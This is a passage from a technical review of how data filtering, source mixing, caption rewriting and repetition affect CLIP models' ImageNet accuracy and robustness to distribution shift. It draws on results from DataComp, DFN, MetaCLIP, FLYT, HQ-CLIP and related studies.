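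The choice of scoring model seems to affect robustness slightly. At the extra-large scale, keeping the top 30% by ViT-B/32 score or by ViT-L/14 score gave 76.4% on ImageNet in both cases, but accuracy on the shifted test sets was 64.0% and 65.5%, respectively. At the large scale, the gap was 0.8 points in the same direction. Gadre and colleagues report one run per filter in these comparisons, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

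Filtering therefore gives higher accuracy on shifted images than random data of the same size, mostly by moving the model further along the line that relates ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted images. This still helps anyone who needs to recognise sketches or oddly placed objects, because the model gets more of them right with the same training compute. Changing the source had a different effect, because models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy could be more than ten points apart on the shifted sets.

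### Filters that select for ImageNet

Filtering by image clusters and by CLIP score gave similar ImageNet accuracy at the large scale, 57.2% and 57.8%, but the cluster filter scored two points lower on the shifted sets. Gadre and colleagues also tried a stronger version of the cluster method, which showed this pattern much more clearly. They counted the ImageNet training images in each cluster, then drew training pairs from a cluster with probability proportional to this count raised to a power α. At α = 1, the clusters have the same proportions as in ImageNet. Smaller values make the proportions more even, and larger ones exaggerate them.

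| Training data, medium scale | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| Sampling with α = 0.2 | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| Sampling with α = 0.5 | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Sampling with α = 1 | 20.7% | 14.5% |
| Sampling with α = 2 | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 27.3% | 23.0% |

With α = 0.5, the model nearly matched the CLIP-score model on ImageNet but scored 3.4 points lower on the shifted sets. Compared with no filtering, copying ImageNet's proportions exactly raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on the shifted sets. Even without a fitted line, this shows that the data suits ImageNet more than its variants. At α = 2, both accuracies fell below those of the unfiltered run, probably because the model saw pairs from a few favoured clusters too many times.

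The cluster filter probably removes many sketches and cartoons, because it keeps only clusters that are the closest match to some ImageNet photograph, and ImageNet's annotators left out drawings and paintings. Removing these pictures would probably lower accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, as removing renditions from LAION did in other experiments. This is an inference from how the filter works, and confirming it would require counting the drawings in each subset.

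The two caption-match filters also target ImageNet classes, yet they stayed within a point of the random-data line. As Shirali and Hardt argued, a caption does little to narrow what a picture looks like, whereas the cluster filter selects images by their appearance. Using ImageNet-21k to select the clusters reduced the shortfall from 2.7 points to 0.7, perhaps because a broader set of target images lets more web images through.

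Part of the shortfall comes from using ImageNet as the reference test. Choosing data that resembles ImageNet raises accuracy on ImageNet in particular, so the line predicts higher accuracy on the shifted test sets than the model's general ability would justify. Shi and colleagues' objection to using a single reference test applies here too, although every model in this comparison trained on data from the same pool.

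Gadre and colleagues got high raw accuracy by combining selection for ImageNet with CLIP score. The resulting DataComp-1B model had the highest accuracy on the shifted sets of all their extra-large filtering runs. It also had the highest average over the 38 tests, 66.3% compared with 65.0% for CLIP score alone, so the benefit extended beyond ImageNet. A 400-million-pair dataset chosen in a similar way also outperformed OpenAI's dataset of the same size by 0.8 points on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

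Balancing the data by object lowered ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 3.8%. Gadre and colleagues ran an object detector over the medium pool and drew equal numbers of images from each of 1,203 categories, plus a group with no detected object. They suspect that the model saw images of rare objects so often that the same image-text pair appeared more than once in a batch. CLIP's loss would then treat the caption from one copy as wrong for the image in another.

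Later filters have improved accuracy more on ImageNet than on the shifted sets. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) trains a model specifically to choose pairs. At the extra-large scale, a model trained on the resulting dataset scores 81.4% on ImageNet and 68.8% on the shifted sets, which is 2.2 and 0.9 points higher than with DataComp-1B.

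## Adding other sources to a filtered web pool

DataComp's second competition, "bring your own data", lets entrants train on any image-text pairs that don't overlap with the tests. Gadre and colleagues used it to combine public sources with each other and with filtered web data. Their results show how much dilution matters in practice, where dilution means that a mixture's accuracy line lies below that of its best source. In short training runs, a mixture of five sources was slightly worse than the best source alone. In runs ten times as long, the mixture was far better than any of the five on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

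### Five sources at two training budgets

| Training data | ImageNet, small | Shifted sets, small | ImageNet, medium | Shifted sets, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-12M | 9.9% | 8.0% | 24.5% | 18.9% |
| LAION, 15 million | 8.3% | 7.6% | 27.0% | 21.5% |
| CC-12M, LAION and RedCaps | 9.7% | 8.4% | 37.6% | 28.7% |
| CC-12M, LAION and Shutterstock | 9.1% | 8.1% | 34.2% | 27.8% |
| Those four and YFCC-15M | 9.3% | 7.6% | 37.1% | 28.5% |

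At the small scale, the five-source model trails CC-12M by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on the shifted sets, but it beats the average of the five single-source models, which is 8.2% on ImageNet and 6.8% on the shifted sets. Two of the three-source mixtures score slightly higher than CC-12M on the shifted sets, though differences this small between single runs could be chance. At the medium scale, the five-source model beats LAION, the best of the five single sources, by 10.1 points on ImageNet and 7.0 on the shifted sets.

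The likely reason is repetition. The five sources together hold about 67 million pairs. A small-scale run processes 12.8 million samples, so a model trained on one source uses most of its pairs about once, while a model trained on the mixture uses about a fifth of the pairs once. At this scale, mixing changes the kind of pairs but adds few different ones. A medium-scale run processes 128 million samples, which is at least eight passes over a single source but only about two over the mixture, so the mixed model trains on four to seven times as many different pairs.

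Repeating data hurts performance even when the source stays the same, as the random subsets of CommonPool showed. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) compares three LAION datasets of different sizes in much longer training runs. After 34 billion samples, a ViT-B/32 model averaged 42.1% over 35 tests when trained on 80 million pairs, 46.4% with 400 million and 50.7% with about 2 billion. On the smallest dataset, the model had stopped improving by 13 billion samples.

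Adding new pairs matters less once repetition is low. The mixture of CC-12M, LAION and RedCaps has about 37 million pairs, so a medium-scale run uses each pair three or four times. Adding Shutterstock and YFCC to this mixture nearly doubled the number of pairs but slightly lowered both accuracies.

### Dilution in the five-source mixture

Dilution may still be present at the medium scale despite the large gain. The small and medium scales use the same encoder, so the two runs for each source define a rough line relating accuracy on the shifted sets to ImageNet accuracy on the logit scale. We can extend each line to 37.1% on ImageNet, the five-source model's accuracy, and compare the predictions for the shifted sets.

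| Source | Shifted accuracy predicted at 37.1% on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| YFCC-15M | 22.1% |
| RedCaps | 24.7% |
| CC-12M | 28.6% |
| LAION, 15 million | 29.0% |
| Shutterstock, 15 million | 31.4% |
| Five-source mixture (measured) | 28.5% |

The mixture is in the middle, as dilution predicts. Lines through two points are unreliable, especially when one has an accuracy below 10%. However, giving every source the slope of 0.90 found for random subsets of CommonPool leads to the same conclusion, with predictions between 22.5% and 30.4%.

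The mixed model is therefore about three points less accurate on the shifted sets than Shutterstock's line would predict, yet more accurate than any model trained on one of the five sources. Using more Shutterstock data would not necessarily have been better. Shutterstock has the highest line, but training on its pairs raises accuracy along that line slowly. The medium-scale model trained on the full Shutterstock collection was less accurate than the mixed model on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, although it was trained on each pair only about once.

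LAION might have been a better source of extra pairs. The published results include no medium-scale run on 67 million LAION pairs, so they don't show whether the mixture did well because of its variety or its size.

### A formula for quality and repetition

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* models this trade-off directly. It assumes that a model's error after n samples is

error = a·nᵇ + d

where b is negative, and a more negative b means that the data reduces error faster. When the model has already seen a dataset k times, b shrinks to b·(1/2)^(k/τ). The half-life τ is the number of repeats after which the data is half as useful. For p datasets of equal size combined, the model takes the average of their b values and multiplies the half-life by p. The half-life grows because contrastive training compares images with the captions of other pairs, and a larger dataset supplies more captions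 to compare.

Mixing a better dataset with a worse one lowers the average quality but keeps the data useful for longer. Suppose one dataset has an exponent b of −0.18 and another has −0.10, and assume for illustration that each has a half-life of two passes. On the first pass, the better dataset alone is more useful than the combination, whose exponent is −0.14. After four passes over the better dataset, its exponent has shrunk to −0.045. The same number of samples makes only two passes over the combination, whose exponent is still about −0.10.

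The values −0.18 and −0.10 are real estimates for the best and fourth-best tenths of DataComp's medium pool, ranked by a version of the CLIP score that ignores text in the image. In the fitted curves, the best tenth became less useful than the fourth-best after about four passes. The formula also predicted ImageNet error for combinations of these tenths from runs on each tenth alone.

These datasets are subsets of one web crawl, divided by quality. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* warns that mixing datasets may change their diversity in ways the formula does not account for. This is more likely when the sources are as different as Reddit and Shutterstock. The formula predicts accuracy, so it does not show where a mixture's accuracy line will be.

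### Adding curated sources to CommonPool

At the largest scale, Gadre and colleagues started with the 3.8 billion CommonPool pairs in the top 30% by CLIP score. They added 109 million pairs from CC-12M, RedCaps, YFCC-15M and Shutterstock's photographs. In two further runs, they upsampled these four sources by including 6 or 18 copies of each added pair in the training set.

| Added to filtered CommonPool | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
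|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.4% | 65.5% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Four sources | 76.6% | 66.0% | 53.9% | 65.9% |
| Four sources, 6 copies | 77.6% | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.9% |
| Four sources, 18 copies | 77.1% | 66.7% | 55.4% | 64.3% |

With one copy, the added pairs make up only 3% of the training data, which probably explains why ImageNet accuracy hardly changes. Six copies raise their share to about 15%, and the model sees each added pair about 17 times. With 18 copies, the share is about a third, the model sees each pair about 40 times, and accuracy falls back slightly. The best number of copies balances the benefit of the curated pairs against the harm of repeating them.

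Higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for almost all of the gain on the shifted sets with six copies. Given the line's slope of 0.90, the predicted accuracy on those sets is 66.9%, and the model scored 67.1%. A better filter helped more than the extra sources did. The DataComp-1B model, trained on data from CommonPool alone, reached 79.2% on ImageNet and 67.9% on the shifted sets. Combining that filter with the four sources might have done better still, but the published results include no such run.

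The same approach had a larger effect at the large scale, where the filtered pool has only 384 million pairs. Adding all five sources from the first table raised ImageNet accuracy from 57.8% to 60.2% and shifted accuracy from 47.4% to 49.8%. Using eight copies raised them further, to 62.4% and 52.0%. Six copies of the version with Shutterstock photographs and without LAION gave higher accuracy on ImageNet (63.5%) but slightly lower accuracy on the shifted sets (51.5%). This fits the earlier finding that Shutterstock's drawings help with the shifted sets, although the two mixtures also differ in other ways.

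### Additions that lowered accuracy

Two much larger additions, COYO and LAION-COCO, made the large-scale model worse on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. COYO has 700 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, and LAION-COCO has 600 million LAION images with captions written by a model.

| Training data, large scale | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered CommonPool | 57.8% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
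| COYO | 54.7% | 45.6% | 54.9% |
| Filtered CommonPool and COYO | 56.1% | 47.2% | 50.8% |
| LAION-COCO | 35.5% | 35.1% | 49.4% |
| Filtered CommonPool and LAION-COCO | 52.2% | 45.7% | 49.8% |

Each of these datasets is larger than the filtered pool, so it made up most of the mixture and lowered the average quality. Adding new pairs to reduce repetition had little benefit, because a large-scale run passes over the filtered pool only three or four times.

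Effective robustness alone would also be misleading for the LAION-COCO mixture. The mixture scores about three points higher on the shifted sets than a line through the filtered CommonPool model would predict, but it is less accurate than that model on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. LAION-COCO's machine-written captions may name objects in general terms, which would lower accuracy more on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes than on shifted sets with fewer classes.

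Retrieval changed in the opposite direction. COYO and LAION-COCO improved it, while the curated sources lowered it by 3.4 to 4.9 points at the largest scale. RedCaps and YFCC probably caused the drop. In the medium-scale runs, the mixture of CC-12M, LAION and Shutterstock scored 34.5% on retrieval, and adding RedCaps and YFCC lowered this to 28.0% even though ImageNet accuracy rose. This explanation is still a guess because no run added the other sources to CommonPool without RedCaps and YFCC.

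### When an extra source helps

Adding a source helps most when the training run would otherwise repeat a small dataset many times. It can also help a large dataset if the new pairs are good enough to repeat, as with the six copies of the curated sources. It is unlikely to help when the existing data is enough for the training budget and the new source is weaker. The earlier advice to take more pairs from the best source still holds for a single distribution shift if the model learns from those pairs quickly.

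Data that a filter wrongly discards is another useful addition. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen and colleagues translated all the captions in DataComp's medium pool into English and filtered the pool again. Before translation, English captions made up about a third of the pool but dominated the best-scoring pairs. After translation, most of the selected pairs had captions that were originally in other languages.

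| Training data, medium pool | ImageNet | Shifted sets | ImageNet, 10 times the training | Shifted sets, 10 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered by original caption | 31.6% | 26.0% | 41.4% | 34.0% |
| Filtered by translated caption | 32.9% | 27.5% | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Both selections | 33.6% | 28.0% | 45.6% | 36.9% |

Using both selections helped about twice as much with longer training, when repetition matters more. The number of pairs does not fully explain the benefit, because a selection of the same size using only original captions did significantly worse. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the images chosen by their original captions and only translated those captions, ImageNet accuracy fell to 30.4%. The improvement therefore seems to come from images that the first filter had missed.

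### Combining sources in newer models

Newer studies of data mixing mostly concern models that generate text or images, and they measure different abilities. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to generate both. It compared web pairs from the MetaCLIP dataset, the same images with machine-written captions, and Shutterstock pairs. The machine-written captions were best for answering questions about images, and the Shutterstock pairs were best for generating images.

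Tong and colleagues then trained the model to produce text from images using MetaCLIP and images from text using Shutterstock. This combined the strengths of both sources across their tests. CLIP has only one training objective, so its sources can't be divided in this way. Tong and colleagues did not measure robustness to shifted images, and their only test on unfamiliar data was a collection of text.

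Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *MaD-Mix*, calculate how much of each kind of data to use when training a model to follow instructions about images. They first average the model's internal vectors for each kind of data, such as charts or mathematics problems. A matrix K holds the inner products between these averages, added up over images and text. The scores and weights are

S = K(K + λI)⁻¹δ, and weight of i = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

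Here δ records whether each kind of data has images, text or both, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the calculation suppresses minor patterns. Data that has more in common with the rest gets more weight. With these weights, a model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 39.2% over ten tests, compared with 38.7% for hand-tuned weights and 38.0% for equal weights. The calculation took less than one GPU-hour.

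*MaD-Mix* did not measure robustness to natural distribution shifts either. Using its rule to weight web sources might even reduce robustness, because a source of drawings would have little in common with the other sources and could get a low weight.

Weighting datasets equally is often hard to improve on. *i1* (2026) reports that equal weights worked well for an image generator trained on 12 public datasets, including YFCC100M and RedCaps, and that tripling any one dataset's weight did not consistently help.

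Adding a dataset also reduces the share of everything else, which makes its effect hard to isolate. In *DecoupleMix*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a dataset for reading text in images to a larger mixture. Without adjusting the shares, this raised text-reading scores by 1.5 points but lowered general scores by 1.1. When they kept each category's share fixed, text-reading scores rose by only 0.3 points and no other category changed by more than 0.6. Most of the original gain therefore came from the larger share of text-reading data. None of their 16 benchmarks tests natural distribution shift, but the same control would help in CLIP experiments, where an added source can change the share of drawings as well as the number of pairs.

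## Learned filters, and whether a better dataset keeps its lead

At DataComp's medium scale, Gadre and colleagues' best filter gave about 30% accuracy on ImageNet. Later methods use trained models to choose pairs or rewrite their captions, and the best exceed 40% with the same image encoder and number of samples seen. Accuracy on the shifted sets has mostly risen by as much as the accuracy line predicts, though caption rewriting is a partial exception. The newer datasets' leads shrink as models and training runs grow.

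### Data Filtering Networks

A data filtering network (DFN) is a model whose only job is to score web pairs, usually a small CLIP model trained on clean data. *Data Filtering Networks* builds its best one as follows:

1. Start from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and continue training on 357 million pairs with captions that people have checked.
2. Fine-tune the model on the training sets of ImageNet and two captioning benchmarks, MS-COCO and Flickr30k.
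3. Score CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs by the similarity of image and caption, and keep the top 15%.

A better classifier does not necessarily make a better filter. Data Filtering Networks tested various CLIP models as filters on the medium pool and found no correlation between a filter's ImageNet accuracy and the accuracy of the model trained on the data it selected. One model filtered as well as OpenAI's, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 30% lower.

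Clean training data mattered much more. The researchers took 10 million pairs from CC-12M, replaced a growing share with unfiltered web pairs, and trained a filter on each mixture. The filters' own ImageNet accuracy fell gradually, but with even a small share of unfiltered pairs, the quality of their selections dropped to only slightly better than no filtering. A plausible reason is that training on mismatched pairs pulls the vectors for each image and its wrong caption together. A classifier can tolerate some of this, but a filter has to give such pairs low scores.

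Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet makes it favor data suited to ImageNet. The next table shows the effects, at the large scale, of this fine-tuning and of adding ImageNet's training images directly to the data.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a filter without fine-tuning | 62.4% | 54.7% | 51.1% | 51.0% | 72.4% |
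| Chosen by a filter fine-tuned on ImageNet | 67.8% | 59.4% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 74.3% |
| First row plus ImageNet's training images | 75.7% | 65.2% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 70.3% |

Adding the images raised ImageNet accuracy by 13 points but did not improve accuracy on ObjectNet or sketches, and it lowered accuracy on renditions. Fine-tuning the filter improved accuracy on all four variants, but by less than on ImageNet. In higher-accuracy runs with a ViT-B/16 encoder, fine-tuning the filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.9% to 76.2%, while the average over DataComp's 38 tests fell from 61.2% to 60.9%.

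The 357 million clean pairs are private, and they account for part of the method's success. *Filter Like You Test* trained a similar filter on CC-12M instead, with the same kind of fine-tuning. At the medium scale, a model trained on its selection scored 34.2% on ImageNet and 27.4% on the shifted sets, compared with 36.7% and 30.3% for a model retrained on the original DFN selection from the same downloaded pool.

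### Limiting common concepts

MetaCLIP needs no filtering model. It follows the recipe that OpenAI described for its dataset, matching captions against a list of keywords and limiting how many pairs each common keyword contributes. Suppose a million captions mention dogs and 500 mention herons. OpenAI's limit of 20,000 pairs per keyword would keep all the heron pairs and cut the dog pairs to 20,000, so the ratio of dog to heron pairs would fall from 2,000 to 1 to 40 to 1. Its 2025 successor, Meta CLIP 2, extends the approach to captions in languages other than English.

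The published MetaCLIP models are too large to compare at DataComp's medium scale, but one can be compared closely at the largest scale. Nezhurina and colleagues list a ViT-L/14 trained on 2.5 billion MetaCLIP pairs that scores 79.2% on ImageNet, the same as the DataComp-1B model with the same encoder and number of samples seen in training. On ImageNet-V2, the two score 72.6% and 72.1%. ImageNet-V2 rarely distinguishes between data sources, so the close scores are little evidence of how the models compare on sketches or household objects.

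Across all the shifted sets, the closest match is between two larger models. A MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 scores 80.5% on ImageNet and 70.0% on the shifted sets, and a ViT-G/14 trained on LAION-2B scores 80.1% and 69.1%. The encoders and image sizes differ, but there is no sign in these scores that balancing keywords moves a model far off the line.

### Learning which pairs help

A high similarity score does not guarantee that a pair is useful for training. *Filter Like You Test* (FLYT) tries to learn usefulness directly, with a scoring model that assigns weights to pairs and a reference CLIP model that trains on them. Each step works like this:

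1. The scoring model gives every pair in a batch of web data a weight w.
2. The reference model, with parameters θ, takes one training step on the weighted batch. In the simplest version, its new parameters are θ₊(w) = θ − η∇L_web(θ, w), where η is the step size.
3. The updated reference model classifies a batch of ImageNet training images, which gives a loss L_ImageNet(θ₊(w)).
4. Since this loss depends on w, its gradient shows which weights should have been higher or lower. The scoring model changes accordingly.

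On its own, the method gave 31.6% on ImageNet, only slightly better than DataComp's filter. It worked much better for combining filters. When the researchers used the same procedure to learn weights for 12 existing scores, the combination reached 35.9%. The fine-tuned DFN score got the largest weight and FLYT's own score the second largest.

They then changed how often each pair appears. The usual practice is to keep the top 20% of pairs and repeat them equally. They instead drew pairs at random according to the learned scores, lowering a pair's score each time it was drawn to limit repeats. The best pairs still recurred often, some of them 56 times in a run of 128 million samples. This raised ImageNet accuracy by another 4.2 points, to 40.1%, but accuracy on the shifted sets rose by only 1.7 points and the 38-test average by 0.4. A stronger penalty on repeats increased the number of distinct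 pairs from 25.7 million to 29.4 million. ImageNet accuracy then fell slightly, to 39.5%, while the 38-test average rose from 37.5% to 37.8%.

### Rewriting the captions

Filters discard a pair when its caption is poor, even if the image is useful. In *HQ-CLIP*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the images a DFN selected and rewrote their captions. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, write 10,000 descriptions from images and their original captions. They then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a smaller open model, on these examples and used it to process about 147 million pairs.

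For each image, the model writes a detailed description, a few short tags, and slightly wrong versions of both. CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, or word pieces, so training uses a random part of the description. Two extra losses train CLIP to predict the tags and to reject the wrong versions.

At the medium scale, training only on rewritten captions gave 35.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.6% for the original captions and 40.9% for a half-and-half mixture. Wei and colleagues suspect that machine-written captions are too alike, which would also fit LAION-COCO's poor ImageNet results.

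### Filtering with the model being trained

Most of these filters depend on a model that someone else has already trained, often OpenAI's CLIP. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) instead train their own CLIP model on the whole pool for a while and then use it to score every pair. The top 30% get double weight in the next round of training, after which the model scores the pool again. They don't remove any pairs, so the model can still learn from a good but difficult example that it scored low at first.

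This works only if a model becomes a better filter as it improves, which seems to conflict with the DFN result. To test it, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained four models from scratch in turn. The first used the whole small pool, and each later model used the 30% of the pool that the previous model rated highest. Average accuracy over the 38 tests rose from 13.5% to 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6%, close to the 15.8% reached with OpenAI's filter.

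The two findings are compatible. The DFN experiments compared models trained on data of different cleanliness, while here all the models learned from the same pool. But the repeated restarts were wasteful. One model trained on the whole pool for as long as the four models combined averaged 18.4%, which is why the actual method continues with a single model.

### Whether the shifted sets gain more than ImageNet predicts

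The next table compares the methods at the medium scale. The predictions start from DataComp's best filter and use the slope of 0.90 from the random subsets of CommonPool. HYPE also scores how specific an image and its caption are, and "HYPE and DFN" combines the selections of both filters.

| Method, medium scale | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image clusters and CLIP score | 29.7% | 23.9% | – | – |
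| DFN | 37.1% | 29.8% | 29.8% | 0.0 |
| HYPE and DFN | 38.2% | 30.3% | 30.7% | −0.4 |
| FLYT | 31.6% | 25.1% | 25.4% | −0.3 |
| FLYT combining 12 scores | 35.9% | 29.4% | 28.8% | +0.6 |
| The same, with controlled repetition | 40.1% | 31.1% | 32.2% | −1.1 |
| HQ-CLIP | 40.5% | 32.3% | 32.5% | −0.2 |

No method is far from its prediction. Filter Like You Test (FLYT) reran DFN on a slightly smaller pool, and using that result would change DFN's difference from its prediction from zero to +0.8, so most of the other methods' differences are too small to interpret. The method that repeats pairs chosen for their effect on ImageNet falls furthest below its prediction.

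DFN falls further behind at larger scales. Compared with DataComp's filter, it is 1.5 points below the prediction at the large scale and 1.8 below at the extra-large scale. A ViT-H/14 trained on a bigger DFN dataset shows a similar gap. It scores 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.3% on the shifted sets, while a ViT-G/14 trained on DataComp-1B scores 83.1% and 74.0%. These two models differ in more than their data, but we would expect a filter fine-tuned on ImageNet to produce a gap in this direction.

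HQ-CLIP looks better when we leave out ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. At the large scale, its accuracy fell from 53.5% to 43.0% on ImageNet-O but rose on every other shifted set. The next table gives its gains over a DFN model trained in the same way. The predictions use a slope of 1, which is a generous estimate of how much ImageNet gains carry over to the shifted sets.

| Scale | Gain on ImageNet | Predicted gain on the four variants | Actual gain on the four variants |
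|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Large | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Extra large | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The new captions seem to be partly responsible. At the large scale, using them without the extra losses lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.0 point but raised the average on the four variants by 0.8 points. The images are the same, so the improvement cannot come from more drawings or unusual photographs. It may come from the captioning model, which was trained on far more data than the CLIP model and can pass on some of that knowledge through its captions. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the result needs to be replicated.

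### Leads at larger scales

DFN and HQ-CLIP have results at several DataComp scales, which allows a first test of whether a lead lasts.

| Lead, in percentage points | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN over DataComp's best filter, ImageNet | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| DFN over DataComp's best filter, shifted sets | 5.9 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| HQ-CLIP over DFN, ImageNet | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| HQ-CLIP over DFN, shifted sets | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

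All four leads shrink, in both logits and percentage points. DFN's lead on the shifted sets falls from 0.30 to 0.04 logits, and its lead on ImageNet falls from 0.33 to 0.14. The pool, the encoder and the length of training all grow together in these comparisons, so we cannot tell which one shrinks the lead.

### OpenAI's data against LAION

A dataset's lead can also grow with compute, and it can do so on one task while shrinking on another. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* trained CLIP models on LAION with up to 34 billion samples and compared them with three of OpenAI's models. For each dataset, the researchers fitted

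error = β · C^α

to the best models at each level of compute C. A more negative α means that error falls faster. The percentages show how much of the error ten times as much compute would remove.

| Task | α, LAION | α, OpenAI's data | Error removed, LAION | Error removed, OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| Shifted sets | −0.13 | −0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| Retrieval, MS-COCO | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% | 11% |
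| Retrieval, Flickr30k | −0.19 | −0.10 | 35% | 21% |

As compute increases, classification improves faster for models trained on OpenAI's data, while retrieval improves faster for models trained on LAION. Both groups use the same encoders and similar training settings. The main remaining difference was batch size, and changing it moved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the data is the most likely cause. But OpenAI's scaling exponents are rough estimates because the curve was fitted to only three models.

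OpenAI's data may not be better for every shift, even though the difference on the shifted sets is large. Wei and colleagues list individual scores for two models with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.2% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| LAION-400M | 67.1% | 59.6% | 77.9% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 33.2% |

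OpenAI's model is far ahead on ImageNet-A, the test set that does not follow the usual accuracy line. On the other four sets, the two models' averages are within a point of each other, though the LAION model is better on sketches and OpenAI's is better on household objects. An exponent fitted to the average over all five sets does not show these differences.

### Error curves for three public datasets

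Nezhurina and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more training runs and little repetition of data. They also used a more flexible curve,

error = A · (C + B)^(−α) + E

where B allows for models near chance and E is the error that no amount of compute removes. For CLIP trained on DataComp, the ImageNet fit gives α = 0.227 and E = 0.111. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 41% of the error above 11.1%. The exponents of two datasets are not directly comparable in this form, because E can differ too, so the researchers compare whole curves.

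They tested the curve by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones.

| Held-out CLIP model | Predicted ImageNet accuracy (95% interval) | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 74.7% (73.8–75.5) | 76.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% (74.4–76.2) | 76.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.3% (76.1–78.4) | 78.4% |

The measured accuracy was above the interval twice and at its upper edge once. Adding more runs roughly halved the error. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the fitted curve, so a predicted gap of one point between two datasets is weak evidence that one is better. Curves without E did even worse, predicting 80.6% for the ViT-H/14. Their larger error is a reason to distrust long extrapolations from the simpler formula used for OpenAI's data and LAION.

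The ranking of datasets was more reliable than the exact predictions. Again, OpenAI's data had the stronger trend on classification, and the cleaned-up version of LAION had the stronger trend on retrieval. DataComp roughly matched the better of the two on each task.

DFN's lead over both public datasets is less certain at larger scales. Its runs stopped at about 300 million samples, and the comparison reaches only a twentieth of the compute of an extra-large DataComp run. Results at DataComp's own scales suggest that the lead continues but narrows. The researchers fitted curves for the shifted sets only on DataComp, so the curves do not show whether one source's advantage on sketches lasts.

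### Repetition and the value of the whole pool

Longer training erodes a filter's advantage when the selected pairs start to repeat. The half-life formula in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* also implies how many repeats k it takes before good data is no more useful than fresh but poorer data:

k = τ · log₂(b_good / b_poor)

Here τ is the half-life and b is each dataset's exponent. For the earlier example, with exponents of −0.18 and −0.10, k is 0.85 half-lives. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* warns that on a pool ten times as large, unfiltered data could overtake LAION-filtered data much later than it did on the medium pool, because larger datasets have longer half-lives.

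The effect also appears with T-MARS, a filter that hides any text in an image before computing the CLIP score. T-MARS originally kept the top 20% of pairs, but keeping more worked better with longer training.

Larger datasets also need longer training before they improve the model. In the LAION experiments, increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs did not help the two smaller encoders at 3 or 13 billion samples seen, but clearly helped them at 34 billion. A ViT-L/14 trained on the smaller dataset hardly improved between 13 and 34 billion samples seen, while one trained on the larger dataset did improve.

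Nicolicioiu and colleagues found a way to keep both the good pairs and the variety. They trained on the small pool for eight times DataComp's usual number of samples and ran each method three times.

| Training data, small pool | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Whole pool, with that top 30% doubled | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| Self-filtering | 9.6% | 8.7% |
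| Final self-filtered mixture, used from the start | 9.9% | 9.3% |

The model trained only on the top 30% of pairs saw each one about 30 times and ended up worse than the model trained without filtering. Training on the whole pool with those top pairs included twice reduces this to about 14 times, and every other pair is seen about seven times. Early in training, the top 30% alone was the best choice.

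The last row shows that a fixed mixture did at least as well as one that improved during training, so the order of the data does not explain the gain. It also shows that a small model can choose data about as well as OpenAI's much larger one. On the shifted test sets, the gain over training on the whole pool is about what the ImageNet gain predicts, given a spread of 0.3 points between runs.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that this result seems to contradict dilution, because mixing good data with worse data helped. They point out that their selected pairs are a subset of the pool, whereas the dilution experiments mixed separate sources. Repetition also matters, because the filtered set was small enough that training on it repeatedly brought diminishing returns. The main tests used pools of 11 million and 128 million pairs, so the best balance for billions of pairs remains unknown.

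## Robustness that the ImageNet variants miss

A model can do well on sketches and oddly placed objects and still fail in ways that the ImageNet variants don't measure. It may recognise an animal only on its usual background, be too confident in wrong answers, or do worse on photographs from poor households. Training on better-filtered data usually improves results on tests of these failures about as much as using a larger encoder does, but calibration and the gap between rich and poor households are exceptions. CLIP-score filters also remove data about some people and places more often than data about others.

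### Animals on unusual backgrounds

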